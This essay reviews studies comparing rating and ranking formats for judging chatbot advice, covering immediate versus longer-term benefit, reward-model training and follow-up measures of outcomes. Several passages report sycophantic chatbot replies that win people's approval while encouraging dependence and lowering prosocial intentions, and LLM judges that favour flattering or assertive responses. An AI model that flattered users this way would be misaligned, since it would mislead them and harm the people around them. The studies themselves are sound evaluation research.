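In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45.0% of pairs for the human raters and 49.1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs for the human raters and 8.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some ties came from the way the researchers processed the answers. They recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses. When they checked how well the human raters agreed with each other, they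 rounded average scores to whole numbers. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5, creating a tie.

Ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose two responses are equally good, and a method gives a tie 40% of the time and each response a win 30% of the time. If the researchers repeated that method, the second result would differ from the first 66% of the time.

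Bansal and colleagues measured consistency within the ranking format by comparing a fourth person's choice with the combined choice of the other three. They counted half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and rankings was 63.1%, so the two formats agreed about as well as people did within the ranking format. The comparison isn't exact, because two groups of three should agree more often than one person and a group of three. Format may therefore have a real effect, but the 59.4% figure greatly overstates it.

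The response pairs also support the error explanation. When ratings and rankings disagreed about a pair, the ratings of the two responses tended to be closer together, and people's direct choices varied more.

The evidence that people attended to different things is weaker. In one of the few cases where the researchers asked for written explanations, people making direct choices liked a response for being dense, while people rating it marked it down for the same reason. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters favoring dense responses and people making direct choices preferring accurate ones. Either may be true of particular cases, but together they don't show a general pattern.

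In a follow-up that comes closer to a proper test, annotators saw two responses together but scored each from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between them. The resulting order differed from the order based on separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. Since both tasks used the same scale, the disagreement can't be due to ranking itself. But the researchers don't report how often two rounds of separate scoring would have disagreed, so there is no way to tell how much of the 58% came from seeing the responses together. They also don't report how many of the differences were ties, or whether the annotators were people or a language model.

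The format also mattered when the researchers evaluated trained systems. They trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings or on its rankings, and used each one to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. Human evaluators then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, the system trained on rankings improved on plain Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When evaluators gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. The researchers emphasise that each system did better than the other under its own format, but the ratings barely separated the two. The lead of 0.7 points amounts to about four of the 553 test questions.

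### When the same people do both tasks

Bansal and colleagues had one group of people rate responses and another rank them, so differences between people could look like differences between formats. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by having the same annotators do both. Annotators read two responses, scored each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one and said how much better it was. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call them equal.

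The two formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the stated preference. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still had a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. We would expect this if people had a single preference and the five-point scale recorded it coarsely.

But this design makes agreement between ratings and choices likely, because an annotator who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is very unlikely to choose the second. The researchers also kept only the three most similar preferences for each task and dropped the 10% of tasks where even those were far apart. This raised the agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Their correlation therefore probably overstates how well the formats agree, while Bansal and colleagues' figure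 understates it.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested how often the models picked the better of two responses. The two formats worked nearly equally well for this purpose. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0%, and the best trained only on preferences scored 92.7%. Using both helped slightly. Training on helpfulness ratings first and preferences afterwards gave 93.7%, and one further adjustment raised this to 94.1%, the top score on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

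Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, used a cleaner design because they asked about the same qualities in both formats. They built a "Wayfinding AI", a health chatbot that asks people about their situation, and compared it with the Google model it was based on. In their final study, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both chatbots, in random order. Participants rated their satisfaction with each chatbot on six qualities right after using it, and at the end said which one they preferred on each quality.

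| Quality | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding AI | Wayfinding AI |
| Relevance of its questions | Wayfinding AI | Wayfinding AI |
| Tailoring to the person | Wayfinding AI | Wayfinding AI |
| Understanding the person's goal | Wayfinding AI | Wayfinding AI |
| Efficiency | Wayfinding AI | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |

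Ratings and rankings gave the same result for five of the six qualities and never favoured opposite chatbots. They disagreed only on efficiency, and this is weak evidence of a conflict because Sayres and colleagues didn't test the difference between the two results. If the disagreement is real, one possible reason is that conversations with the Wayfinding AI were longer, at an average of 4.5 turns compared with 3.7, and it is hard to know whether a conversation took too long until you have had a shorter one.

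These are group results, so they don't show how many individuals contradicted themselves. The chatbots also had different screen layouts, which may have affected both sets of answers. Participants preferred the Wayfinding AI on four qualities but had no clear preference about which chatbot to use for a future question, which a researcher who only added up the qualities would have missed.

### Distracting features and language model judges

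The strongest evidence that comparison changes what a judge rewards comes from a study whose judges were all language models. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models, two versions each of Llama and Qwen, judge other models' responses.

The researchers recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of direct comparisons. When they scored the responses separately, the order flipped in only 9% of cases.

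A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also rarely flip, so the researchers ran a second test with verifiable answers. They asked the judges to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both responses followed every instruction, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%. In direct comparisons, the judges picked the correct response much less often when the response that broke an instruction sounded assertive. Separate scoring remained accurate, so it wasn't stable in this test just because it failed to distinguish between responses.

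The first test is harder to interpret because its questions were open-ended. A more confident answer to such a question may be better, in which case switching to it isn't a mistake. It is also uncertain whether people would behave like these models. If they did, forced rankings would exaggerate the appeal of flattering or confident replies, which would be a serious problem for studies of advice.

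### What a rater can judge without a comparison

Psychologists have found clearer reversals in people. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but students who saw only the new-looking one offered more than those who saw only the larger one.

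He attributed this to how easy each feature is to judge alone. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they learn that the other dictionary has 20,000.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes another experiment, in which students set salaries for two programmers. One had good grades and had written 10 programs in the relevant language, and the other had weaker grades and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the more experienced programmer and $31,200 to the one with better grades. When each student saw only one candidate, the average offers were $26,800 for the more experienced programmer and $32,700 for the one with better grades.

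Everyone in these experiments answered with an amount of money, so only the viewing conditions differed. In each experiment, one of the two preferences was not significant on its own, but the shift between viewing conditions was too large to be random error.

The same could happen with advice. A rater can tell immediately whether a reply is kind, but she may not notice that it omits the risk of a court case until she reads another reply that mentions it. Seeing the replies together should therefore favor the one whose advantages are hard to judge when it is read alone. The effect should be smaller for a rater who knows about debt, because she would notice the omission anyway.

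Length may also matter. *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* (Weaver and Garcia) reports that people tend to average the information about an option they see alone and add it up when they see options side by side. If that applies to AI responses, adding three minor tips to a response that already gives a good plan would lower its rating when it is rated alone but improve its rank.

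The ratings in the advice studies aren't entirely separate, however, because raters can compare each reply with earlier ones they remember. In the CHI study, only each person's first rating was unaffected by such comparisons. Since the order was random, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues could analyse those first ratings separately, but 161 raters would give them about 40 per source, enough to detect only large differences.

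### Does ranking already favour longer-term benefit?

Another explanation for these reversals is that people have conflicting motives. In *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) describe a conflict between what people want to do, based on their feelings, and what they think they should do, based on reasoning. They argue that this conflict helps explain a group of preference reversals that researchers had recently discovered.

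Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment that shows how this might work. Participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each side $500. When they compared the two directly, 75% found the $600 settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. An unequal settlement may feel insulting on its own, but next to the equal one it is obviously worth $100 more.

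In the loan case, the man wants the comforting reply but should follow the plan. If seeing options side by side favours the "should" option, raters may lean towards the plan whenever they rank, even if the question doesn't mention the future. A researcher who compared separate ratings with a longer-term ranking could then attribute a difference to the time horizon when it came from seeing the replies side by side.

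Hsee's explanation also fits the neighbour experiment, since equality is easier to judge alone than the value of $600. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the sensible option's advantage is obvious. For example, most raters can see that a payday loan is dangerous without reading a safer reply. Seeing both replies should therefore make little difference if Hsee's explanation is right, but should still help the safer reply if the want/should explanation is right.

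Rankings of advice may not favour "should". The want/should conflict concerns a person's own choices, and a stranger ranking replies for the man may not feel his wish for comfort. The language model judges also erred in the other direction, since comparison made them more responsive to confidence and flattery. If human rankings do favour "should", they may poorly predict which advice people take. O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues (2002), in *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*, found that behaviour is more closely linked to what people want.

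### Separating the format from the horizon

The two Kumar papers show the replies side by side for both rankings, so any bias this creates changes the gap between the rankings only if it affects them unequally. Suppose raters who each see one reply score the comforting reply 1.0 point higher than the plan for benefit tonight and 1.0 point lower for benefit over the summer. The horizon then changes the difference between the replies by 2.0 points. If seeing both replies cuts the comforting reply's lead for tonight to 0.4 points and leaves the summer scores the same, a researcher who uses only side-by-side judgments will find a change of 1.4 points and underestimate the effect of the horizon.

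Finding out why ratings and rankings disagree requires an experiment that independently varies whether people see the responses separately or together, whether they rate or rank them, and whether they judge immediate or longer-term benefit. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* offers a partial model. In that study, people either chose between gambles or set prices for them, and saw the gambles either separately or together. Whether they were choosing or pricing, they preferred the riskier gambles when they saw them separately and the safer ones when they saw them together.

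For advice, a researcher could again keep the criterion the same and change only the period, with one version that names no period. She would randomly assign raters to groups and make these comparisons:

| What changes between groups | What stays the same | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One reply or all replies on screen | Scores, period | Seeing the replies together changes judgments |
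| Scores or a ranking | All replies on screen, period | The type of answer matters |
| Tomorrow or the summer | Viewing, type of answer | The horizon matters |
| Nothing, with new raters | Everything | Ordinary error |

Bansal and colleagues' follow-up lacks only the last comparison. The groups given no time period would show whether an ordinary ranking is closer to the ranking for tomorrow or the ranking for the summer.

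She should use as many responses as the advice studies do, because results for pairs may not hold for larger sets. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the preference reversal. Tripathi and colleagues found that replacing one response in a set of three reversed a language model's ordering of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

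This experiment needs many people because the groups are separate and each person can score only one reply. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the researcher needs about 390 people per reply for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between two replies. To detect a 0.3-point change in that difference between tomorrow and the summer, she needs about twice as many people for each combination of reply and period.

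## Whether naming the time horizon changes which response wins

In all four studies in the two Kumar papers, raters ranked the same replies twice, answering a different question each time. If the same source wins under both questions, a researcher who only wants to know the winner can skip the second ranking. The leading source did change in some of these studies, but only one of them reports a test of the change.

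### Chatbots against Reddit comments

For the first CHI study, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues collected the top 1,000 posts asking for advice on r/getdisciplined between April 2022 and April 2024. They removed posts about crises and self-harm and posts with unusable comments, which left 300, and drew 50 at random. Each post had four replies: the top-voted comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of votes, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most advanced model at the time, and they included the older GPT-4o because many users had publicly asked OpenAI to bring it back after GPT-5 came out.

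The 161 raters ranked both chatbots clearly above both human comments from Reddit, for overall effectiveness and for longer-term impact, so either ranking alone would have shown that these chatbots beat the comments. The researchers write that the chatbots' lead grew when raters considered the longer term, but they don't report a test of that increase.

The order of the two chatbots is less certain. In the overall ranking they differed by less than half a standard error (t(160) = −0.46, p ≈ 0.65). In the longer-term ranking GPT-4o was ahead by 1.78 standard errors (p ≈ 0.08), which isn't significant at the usual 5% level. This is reported in the results section, but the discussion states that GPT-4o "was preferred" when raters considered long-term benefit, and that the framing of the question changed the ranking order. Those claims are stronger than the tests support, because neither ranking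 showed a reliable difference between the two chatbots.

The claim about framing needs a paired test of the change, which the paper doesn't report, but the published figures allow a rough guess at how it would have come out. If the researchers subtracted in the same order both times, GPT-4o's position relative to GPT-5 moved by 0.46 + 1.78 = 2.24 standard errors. If the standard errors were also about equal, and *r* is the correlation between raters' answers to the two questions,

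t = 2.24 / √(2(1 − *r*))

The change isn't significant if the correlation is zero (t = 1.58), but it is just significant if the correlation is 0.4 (t = 2.04). The published intervals imply a correlation of about 0.4 for the main comparison in the second July study. So the question may have affected how raters compared the two chatbots, even though the data don't show that they preferred GPT-4o for the longer term.

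### Edited advice

In the second CHI study, 49 new raters judged edited replies to 25 of the same posts. A language model edited the top Reddit comment and the GPT-4o reply in two ways. In one, it looked for gaps and filled them on its own, and in the other, it followed suggestions that raters had written in the first study.

| Place | Overall effectiveness | Longer-term impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reddit comment, edited by the model alone | GPT-4o reply, edited by the model alone |
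| 2 | GPT-4o reply, edited by the model alone | GPT-4o reply, edited with suggestions |
| 3 | GPT-4o reply, edited with suggestions | Reddit comment, edited by the model alone |
| 4 | Reddit comment, edited with suggestions | Reddit comment, edited with suggestions |

The Reddit comment edited by the model alone fell from first place to third. In the ratings, editing brought the Reddit comments much closer to the GPT-4o replies on most of the seven-point scales, but the replies that started from GPT-4o still generally did better. A researcher would therefore have chosen an edited GPT-4o reply based on the ratings alone, but an edited Reddit comment based on the overall ranking alone.

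No reported test supports the reversal, and Kumar, Zhang and colleagues say only that preferences "seem to shift". The sample is also small for detecting a reversal, with 98 rankings per question from 49 people with two posts each. If people rank four similar replies almost at random, the difference between two replies in probability of superiority must exceed about 12 percentage points to be significant. A change in that difference from one question to the other must exceed about 13 points if the answers to the two questions have a correlation of 0.4.

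The GPT-4o replies did better under the longer-term question in both CHI studies, which is mildly encouraging. But the second study used half of the first study's posts and edited versions of the same replies, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. The reversal in the second study is a good reason to run a larger one.

### Replies that lose on both questions

Raters in the first July study clearly disliked the three versions of the baseline model that Kumar, Vold and colleagues had trained to imitate human replies. One version learned to write only the reply. Another learned to write a short plan first, and the third learned to first write a reason for the advice, using reasons the researchers had reconstructed from the human replies.

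Two more sources used the untrained baseline with extra instructions. The planning prompt instructed the model to first work out whether the person needed comfort, accountability, practical help or something else. The label prompt described how comforting or challenging the human reply had been, and how far it had engaged with the person's own choices. A chatbot wouldn't have this information for a new question, so the researchers used the label prompt only as a diagnostic.

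The table gives each source's probability of superiority over the other five, from 178 raters, with 95% intervals.

| Source | Wanted now | Help later |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.4% (63.1–67.8) | 66.7% (64.2–69.2) |
| Planning prompt | 64.9% (62.5–67.2) | 61.9% (59.4–64.4) |
| Label prompt | 64.8% (62.2–67.3) | 61.1% (58.4–63.7) |
| Imitation, reply alone | 36.5% (34.2–38.8) | 38.3% (35.8–40.8) |
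| Imitation, plan first | 31.6% (29.1–34.1) | 33.7% (31.1–36.4) |
| Imitation, reason first | 36.8% (34.4–39.3) | 38.2% (35.8–40.6) |

The imitation models did badly on both questions. Raters placed them above the baseline in 23% to 25% of rankings for what the person would want now, and in 25% to 26% for what would help later. Adding back the people the researchers had excluded for speed didn't change this conclusion.

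One of the paper's test posts suggests why. A man takes fatty food away from his wife, who has had her gallbladder removed and feels ill when she eats it, and asks whether he is in the wrong. The model trained only on human replies generates "YTA. You need to work on your attitude" (YTA is Reddit shorthand for "you're the asshole"). This reply wouldn't comfort him in the moment or tell him what to do differently in the longer term.

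The two prompted versions matched the baseline in the immediate ranking but trailed it in the longer-term one, so the immediate ranking alone would have shown no difference among the three. The paper doesn't report a paired test of the change between rankings. If the two rankings had a correlation of 0.4 here too, the falls of 3.0 and 3.7 points would be about 2.2 and 2.5 times their standard errors, and so unlikely to be due to chance alone.

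Carelessness could explain part of the pattern. Raters who were tired by the time they reached the longer-term question would have ranked more randomly, which pulls every source's win rate towards 50%. That would lower the prompted versions' win rates and raise the imitation models', as happened. But it should also have lowered the baseline's, which instead rose slightly. The prompted versions therefore probably did somewhat worse against the baseline on the longer-term question, for reasons the study doesn't identify.

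### A change that was tested

The second July study compared the baseline with three models trained on text written by language models instead of people. Kumar, Vold and colleagues had the baseline write several replies to each situation, some with guidance drawn from the human reply. They then picked the reply whose approach was closest to the human's, judging by how much it comforted or challenged the person and engaged with their choices. They trained the baseline to imitate these replies, which produced the first model, which I will call the approach-trained model.

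The quality-trained model was trained with reinforcement learning, using a language model's ratings on the five criteria as the reward. The two-step model received the approach training first, then the quality training.

The 159 raters ranked all four sources. The table shows how often they placed each trained model above the baseline.

| Model | Wanted now | Help later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
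| Approach-trained | 51.6% (47.5–55.8) | 52.7% (48.6–56.8) | +1.1 |
| Quality-trained | 51.4% (47.5–55.5) | 51.1% (47.5–54.7) | −0.3 |
| Two-step | 49.5% (45.8–53.3) | 56.3% (52.4–60.1) | +6.8 |

Raters ranked the two-step model above the baseline about 315 times out of 636 for immediate benefit and about 358 times for longer-term benefit, a net gain of 43. This is a paired gap of 6.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0).

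The order of the four sources also changed. The two-step model had the lowest probability of superiority for immediate benefit (48.8%) and the highest for longer-term benefit (52.9%). But the sources were too close together for the study to establish which was first on either question. It gives good evidence only that the two-step model did better relative to the baseline on longer-term benefit than on immediate benefit.

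The two-step model's replies may partly explain this result. On a separate set of posts, a language model judge scored replies from 1 to 5 for emotional validation and for accepting the user's view of the situation. Training lowered the average for validation from 4.36 to 3.57 and the average for acceptance from 4.68 to 3.92. In the gallbladder case, the baseline reply describes the husband's concern as "commendable", while the two-step reply warns him that taking her food away "can easily cross into overstepping". Raters might plausibly expect that warning to do him more good later. Surprisingly, they didn't expect people to like such replies less now, although the interval for the immediate ranking still allows for a loss of about four points.

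Kumar, Vold and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they can't claim to have chosen these comparisons in advance. When they corrected for six ranking comparisons, the interval for the two-step model's longer-term result widened to 50.9% to 61.5%, still above 50%. They don't give a corrected interval for the gap. Correcting for three gaps, one per trained model, would widen the gap's interval to roughly 1.7 to 11.9 points.

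These corrections don't account for interim looks at the data, which raise the chance of a false positive, or for several raters having judged the same situation. The paper lists checks that exclude possibly careless raters but doesn't report the results. The 17 people who never reordered a list can't have created the gap, which would be about 7.6 points without them.

### More help and more harm

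Raters also gave the two-step model a higher harm rating than the baseline, by 0.21 points on the seven-point scale (0.08 to 0.34). After a correction for fifteen rating comparisons, the interval runs from 0.007 to 0.399, so it only just excludes zero. Truth and accountability rose by 0.15 points, but the interval for that increase includes zero after the same correction. The differences in tone fit, understanding and bloat were all 0.03 points or less.

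A reader who saw only these ratings would probably conclude that the training had achieved little and might have made the advice more dangerous. The ratings don't measure expected help, which is covered by the longer-term ranking, so they couldn't have shown the main improvement. The rankings alone would lead a reader to conclude that the model gives more useful advice without losing any appeal, and would give no reason to look for harm. The language model judges' scores wouldn't have given a reason either, since they rated the two-step model 0.36 points less harmful than the baseline.

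Raters expected the same model to help more and to do more harm, which seems odd, especially as the longer-term question included protection among the things to consider. One explanation is that advice that requires more of people can lead to both better and worse outcomes. If the man with the loan calls his lender, he may get a lower payment or a demand for the full amount. A rater can think both are more likely than if he only tries to be gentle with himself, and so give the reply a higher harm rating, but still rank it first because she expects the call to go well.

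Another explanation is that some raters noticed the help and others noticed the harm. The researchers could test this by checking the harm ratings from people who ranked the two-step model above the baseline. If those ratings are also raised, the same people saw both help and harm, but if the increase comes entirely from people who ranked it below the baseline, raters disagreed about the advice. The paper doesn't report this comparison. The result would affect what a developer should do, because raters who agree that the advice is risky but worthwhile may be pointing to a missing warning, while raters who disagree may be thinking of different situations.

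### Does the horizon matter only between close competitors?

In these studies, the leading source changed between the two questions only when the competitors were closely matched. The chatbots beat the Reddit comments on both questions, and the baseline beat the imitation models on both. The leader changed among four edited replies that the researchers considered strong, and among four versions of the same small model.

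This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a source that wins 24% of its comparisons has to gain 26 percentage points to reach 50%, while one that wins 49.5% has to gain only half a point. So the pattern doesn't show that raters ignore the time horizon when one reply is much worse. Their opinions might change as much as they do when the replies are close, without changing which reply wins.

Thurstone's scale converts win rates into distances, which lets us compare the changes fairly. On this scale, the two-step model's move from 49.5% to 56.3% is as large as a move from 24% to about 30%. The imitation models moved by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the time horizon mattered less for them. That makes sense if a curt or cynical reply is bad for the same reasons in the short and long term.

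However, being close to the baseline wasn't enough to produce a change. The approach-trained and quality-trained models were about as close to it as the two-step model, and the question made almost no difference to either. The three models differ in how often they challenge people. In posts where good advice would have to question the person's account, language model judges counted how often each model made such a challenge central to its reply without showing contempt. The quality-trained model did so in 28.6% of these posts, the approach-trained model in 39.5% and the two-step model in 51.0%. The changes between now and later were −0.3, 1.1 and 6.8 points, respectively.

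Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and their changes may differ partly by chance. But the results suggest that naming the horizon changes the winner when the replies are about equally good and differ in something that raters value more in one period than in the other. The comforting reply and the plan in the loan case meet both conditions. Two equally sympathetic versions of the plan meet only the first, so a developer comparing them would probably learn little from a second ranking.

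### Are raters just following the wording?

These results may reflect the wording of the instructions rather than the time horizon. Raters may have taken the phrase "even if less comforting" as a hint to rank the challenging reply higher, whether or not they believed it would help.

The first July study is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that raters promoted whatever was less comforting when they ranked for longer-term benefit. If they had, the imitation models should have gained a lot in that ranking, because their replies were often harsh. In 199 situations where the human reply had challenged the person constructively, a language model judge classified 57% to 68% of the imitations as challenges that offered no way forward. Raters still placed them below the baseline about three-quarters of the time, so they were at least judging whether the harshness was useful.

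A more plausible version of this explanation is that raters may promote a less comforting reply only when it is otherwise sound. The cue would then do nothing for the imitation models and help the two-step model most, which matches the results. The link between challenge and the size of the change fits this explanation as well as it fits a sincere belief that being challenged helps people later. The cue could also affect the immediate ranking. If raters ranked the two-step model lower for immediate benefit because the instructions stressed comfort, part of the gap comes from that ranking and not from the longer-term one.

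The CHI questions don't mention comfort, so a clear change in those studies would have answered part of the objection, but those are the studies without a test.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, found a reversal with a question that names no time period. They studied people who let chatbots settle personal questions for them, such as whether to quit a job. They trained small open models to give fewer verdicts and more help with thinking the question through, then had 200 crowdworkers compare the original replies with the new ones. The crowdworkers favoured the original replies for immediate preference, but favoured the new ones when asked which would help someone "develop their own interpretation".

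This result shows that changing the criterion can reverse a preference without any mention of the future. But the researchers had trained the new models to leave the interpretation to the user, so their second question comes close to asking people to spot the reply that does this. People could pick that reply without believing it would leave anyone better off. The main text also doesn't report the size of either majority or whether the same people answered both questions. Answering both could have encouraged some people to switch.

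The same paper reports a similar result for chatbots. Telling a model that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone made its replies less like verdicts, whereas telling it only to reason about the user's long-term goals didn't change them enough. Naming the goal mattered more than pointing to the future for models, though human raters may respond differently.

Raters who honestly apply the criteria they are given are answering the question they were asked, but the rankings are misleading if raters are instead guessing what the researcher hopes to find.

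A researcher could measure how much raters' guesses about what she wants affect their rankings. She would tell one group that she expects challenging replies to help more in the longer run, tell another that she expects comforting ones to, and give both groups the same two rankings. If the two-step model's gap were 9 points in the first group and 5 in the second, even open hints would have moved the result by only a few points, and a subtle cue in the instructions would be unlikely to account for a gap of 6.8. If the gap were 14 points in one group and zero in the other, raters would be willing to give whatever answer they think she wants, and the July result could come mostly from its wording.

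## Whether predicted longer-term benefit comes true, and what that means for training

A rater who ignores every hint in the instructions and sincerely expects the challenging reply to help more may still be wrong. Only the man with the loan will find out whether the plan works, and these studies don't include a follow-up with him.

Sceptics therefore accept only follow-up as evidence of longer-term benefit. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained and can adjust, but the July raters never learned what happened to anyone whose post they read. They couldn't find out whether they overrate blunt advice, for example, and a wrong guess had no consequences for them. Adding raters doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. If 1,000 people wrongly believe that a stern reply gets debtors to act, their ratings will produce a very narrow interval around the wrong answer. The intervals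 in the July paper show how consistently raters expect one source to help more, not how likely it is to do so.

Both Kumar teams accept that preferences don't show whether people benefit in the longer term. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues write that they measured perceived quality and preference, not changes in behaviour or well-being. They call for field trials that record whether people complete a small first step and how long they keep going, and for tests of whether preferences like these predict real use and outcomes. Kumar, Vold and colleagues say that such preferences can be useful intermediate signals but can't replace longitudinal studies. They also didn't measure whether people would stop using a model that challenges them.

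### What happens when researchers ask again

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's response twice. The first request appears after the conversation. The second appears when the person opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used the extension for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart.

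| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

People rated the responses lower on all five qualities the second time. One participant had relied on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy and confidently passed it on to colleagues, until one of them explained that the policy had been repealed. The participant could not have caught that mistake on first impression, and a stranger predicting the response's longer-term benefit probably wouldn't have either.

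The statistical evidence is weak. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the p-value is .068, the value this kind of test gives when only four people's averages changed, all in the same direction. The tests therefore probably used one average per person, which makes the sample only eight people. The result for trust would no longer be significant after correcting for testing five qualities.

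The researchers describe people reassessing responses after acting on them, but acknowledge that an email doesn't prove anyone acted. About 69% of the conversations they captured concerned homework, which is quite different from a personal crisis. They had no comparison group that rated responses again without a related email, and people who give high first ratings often give somewhat lower ones the next time, whatever has happened since.

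A comparison group matters because people's opinions of a chatbot change with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some participants, the chatbot had a summary of their earlier conversations or of a survey about their lives, while for others it had no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. Without the participants whose chatbot had no personal information, the researchers might have credited personalisation with changes that would have happened anyway. The result is also a reason not to treat a first-day rating as a person's settled opinion.

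### Following advice without feeling better

The largest of these studies, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), measured what people did and how they felt weeks later. It randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to nine groups, and each person talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. People in eight of the groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and those in the ninth chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

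Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice. Even among those with very severe problems, 62% did. People were no less likely to follow advice that was more consequential, harder to reverse or more time-consuming. In the hobbies group, 59.5% also reported following advice, so some of these reports reflect what people say after any friendly conversation.

Discussing a problem lowered people's well-being at first. By the second survey, those who had received advice were doing no better or worse than those who had talked about hobbies. The advice may still have been useful, since both kinds of conversation could have helped and the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot. Measuring general well-being can also miss the benefit of advice on a single problem. The man with the loan might get a lower monthly payment and still feel about as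 worried three weeks later.

Looking only for improvement can also be misleading. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a well-being app for US college students, distinguishes boosting, where people end up better than they started, from buffering, where they get worse more slowly than a comparison group. Good advice about a debt might only keep things from getting worse, so a follow-up survey without a comparison group would make it look like a failure.

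The trial still creates a problem for longer-term rankings because people followed the advice but got no extra benefit from it. A rater could be good at judging which reply the man would act on but poor at judging which would leave him better off.

However, the version of the advice may matter. People whose chatbot had detailed information about them followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and later reported higher well-being than people whose chatbot lacked that information. If versions of the same chatbot can lead to different outcomes, raters have a difference in outcomes to try to predict.

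### Harm that neither ranking covers

Flattering advice can affect people other than the person who receives it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports experiments on this. Kumar, Vold and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can prefer replies that agree with them. Akbulut and colleagues cite it as evidence that sycophantic advice makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit in a conflict.

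Together, these findings give good reason to distrust immediate preference, since people may like replies that make them harder for others to live with. But the findings don't show that a longer-term ranking would do better. Raters in both Kumar papers judge benefit to the person who wrote the post. If he has hidden the debt from his wife and a reply reassures him that he needn't tell her yet, a rater could honestly rank that reply first for both immediate and longer-term benefit while believing that it is bad for her. The experiments also measured intentions, which people don't always act on.

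### Testing the forecast itself

None of these studies directly tests a longer-term ranking. A direct test would require raters to rank replies by expected longer-term benefit and researchers to find out what happened to the people who received them.

Researchers could test these predictions cheaply using existing conversations. Luettgau and colleagues have records of what the chatbot said and how participants were doing weeks later. With the participants' permission, new raters could read pairs of conversations about similar problems and predict which person benefited more. People who started out happier would probably also end up happier, so researchers would have to adjust for participants' well-being before the conversation. Even then, a rater might predict correctly by spotting the more capable person rather than the better advice.

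A randomised trial avoids that problem. Raters would first rank two replies to each person's problem for immediate and for longer-term benefit. The researcher would keep only the cases where the two rankings disagree, then randomly send each person either the reply ranked first for immediate benefit or the one ranked first for longer-term benefit. If the longer-term rankings are accurate, people sent the reply ranked first for longer-term benefit should be doing better on average than the others after a month or two. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, she would again need about 390 people in each group, which is about a third as many in total as Luettgau and colleagues recruited. She would have to discard many cases to reach that number, since raters often rank the same reply first for both kinds of benefit.

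Until someone runs such a trial, the closest evidence comes from research on persuasion, where people judge how effective a message is and researchers then measure its actual effect. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues relied on this research for their "likely to be effective" statement, citing a 2024 randomised trial by Ma and colleagues, *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship Between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*, for the claim that perceived effectiveness predicts behaviour change.

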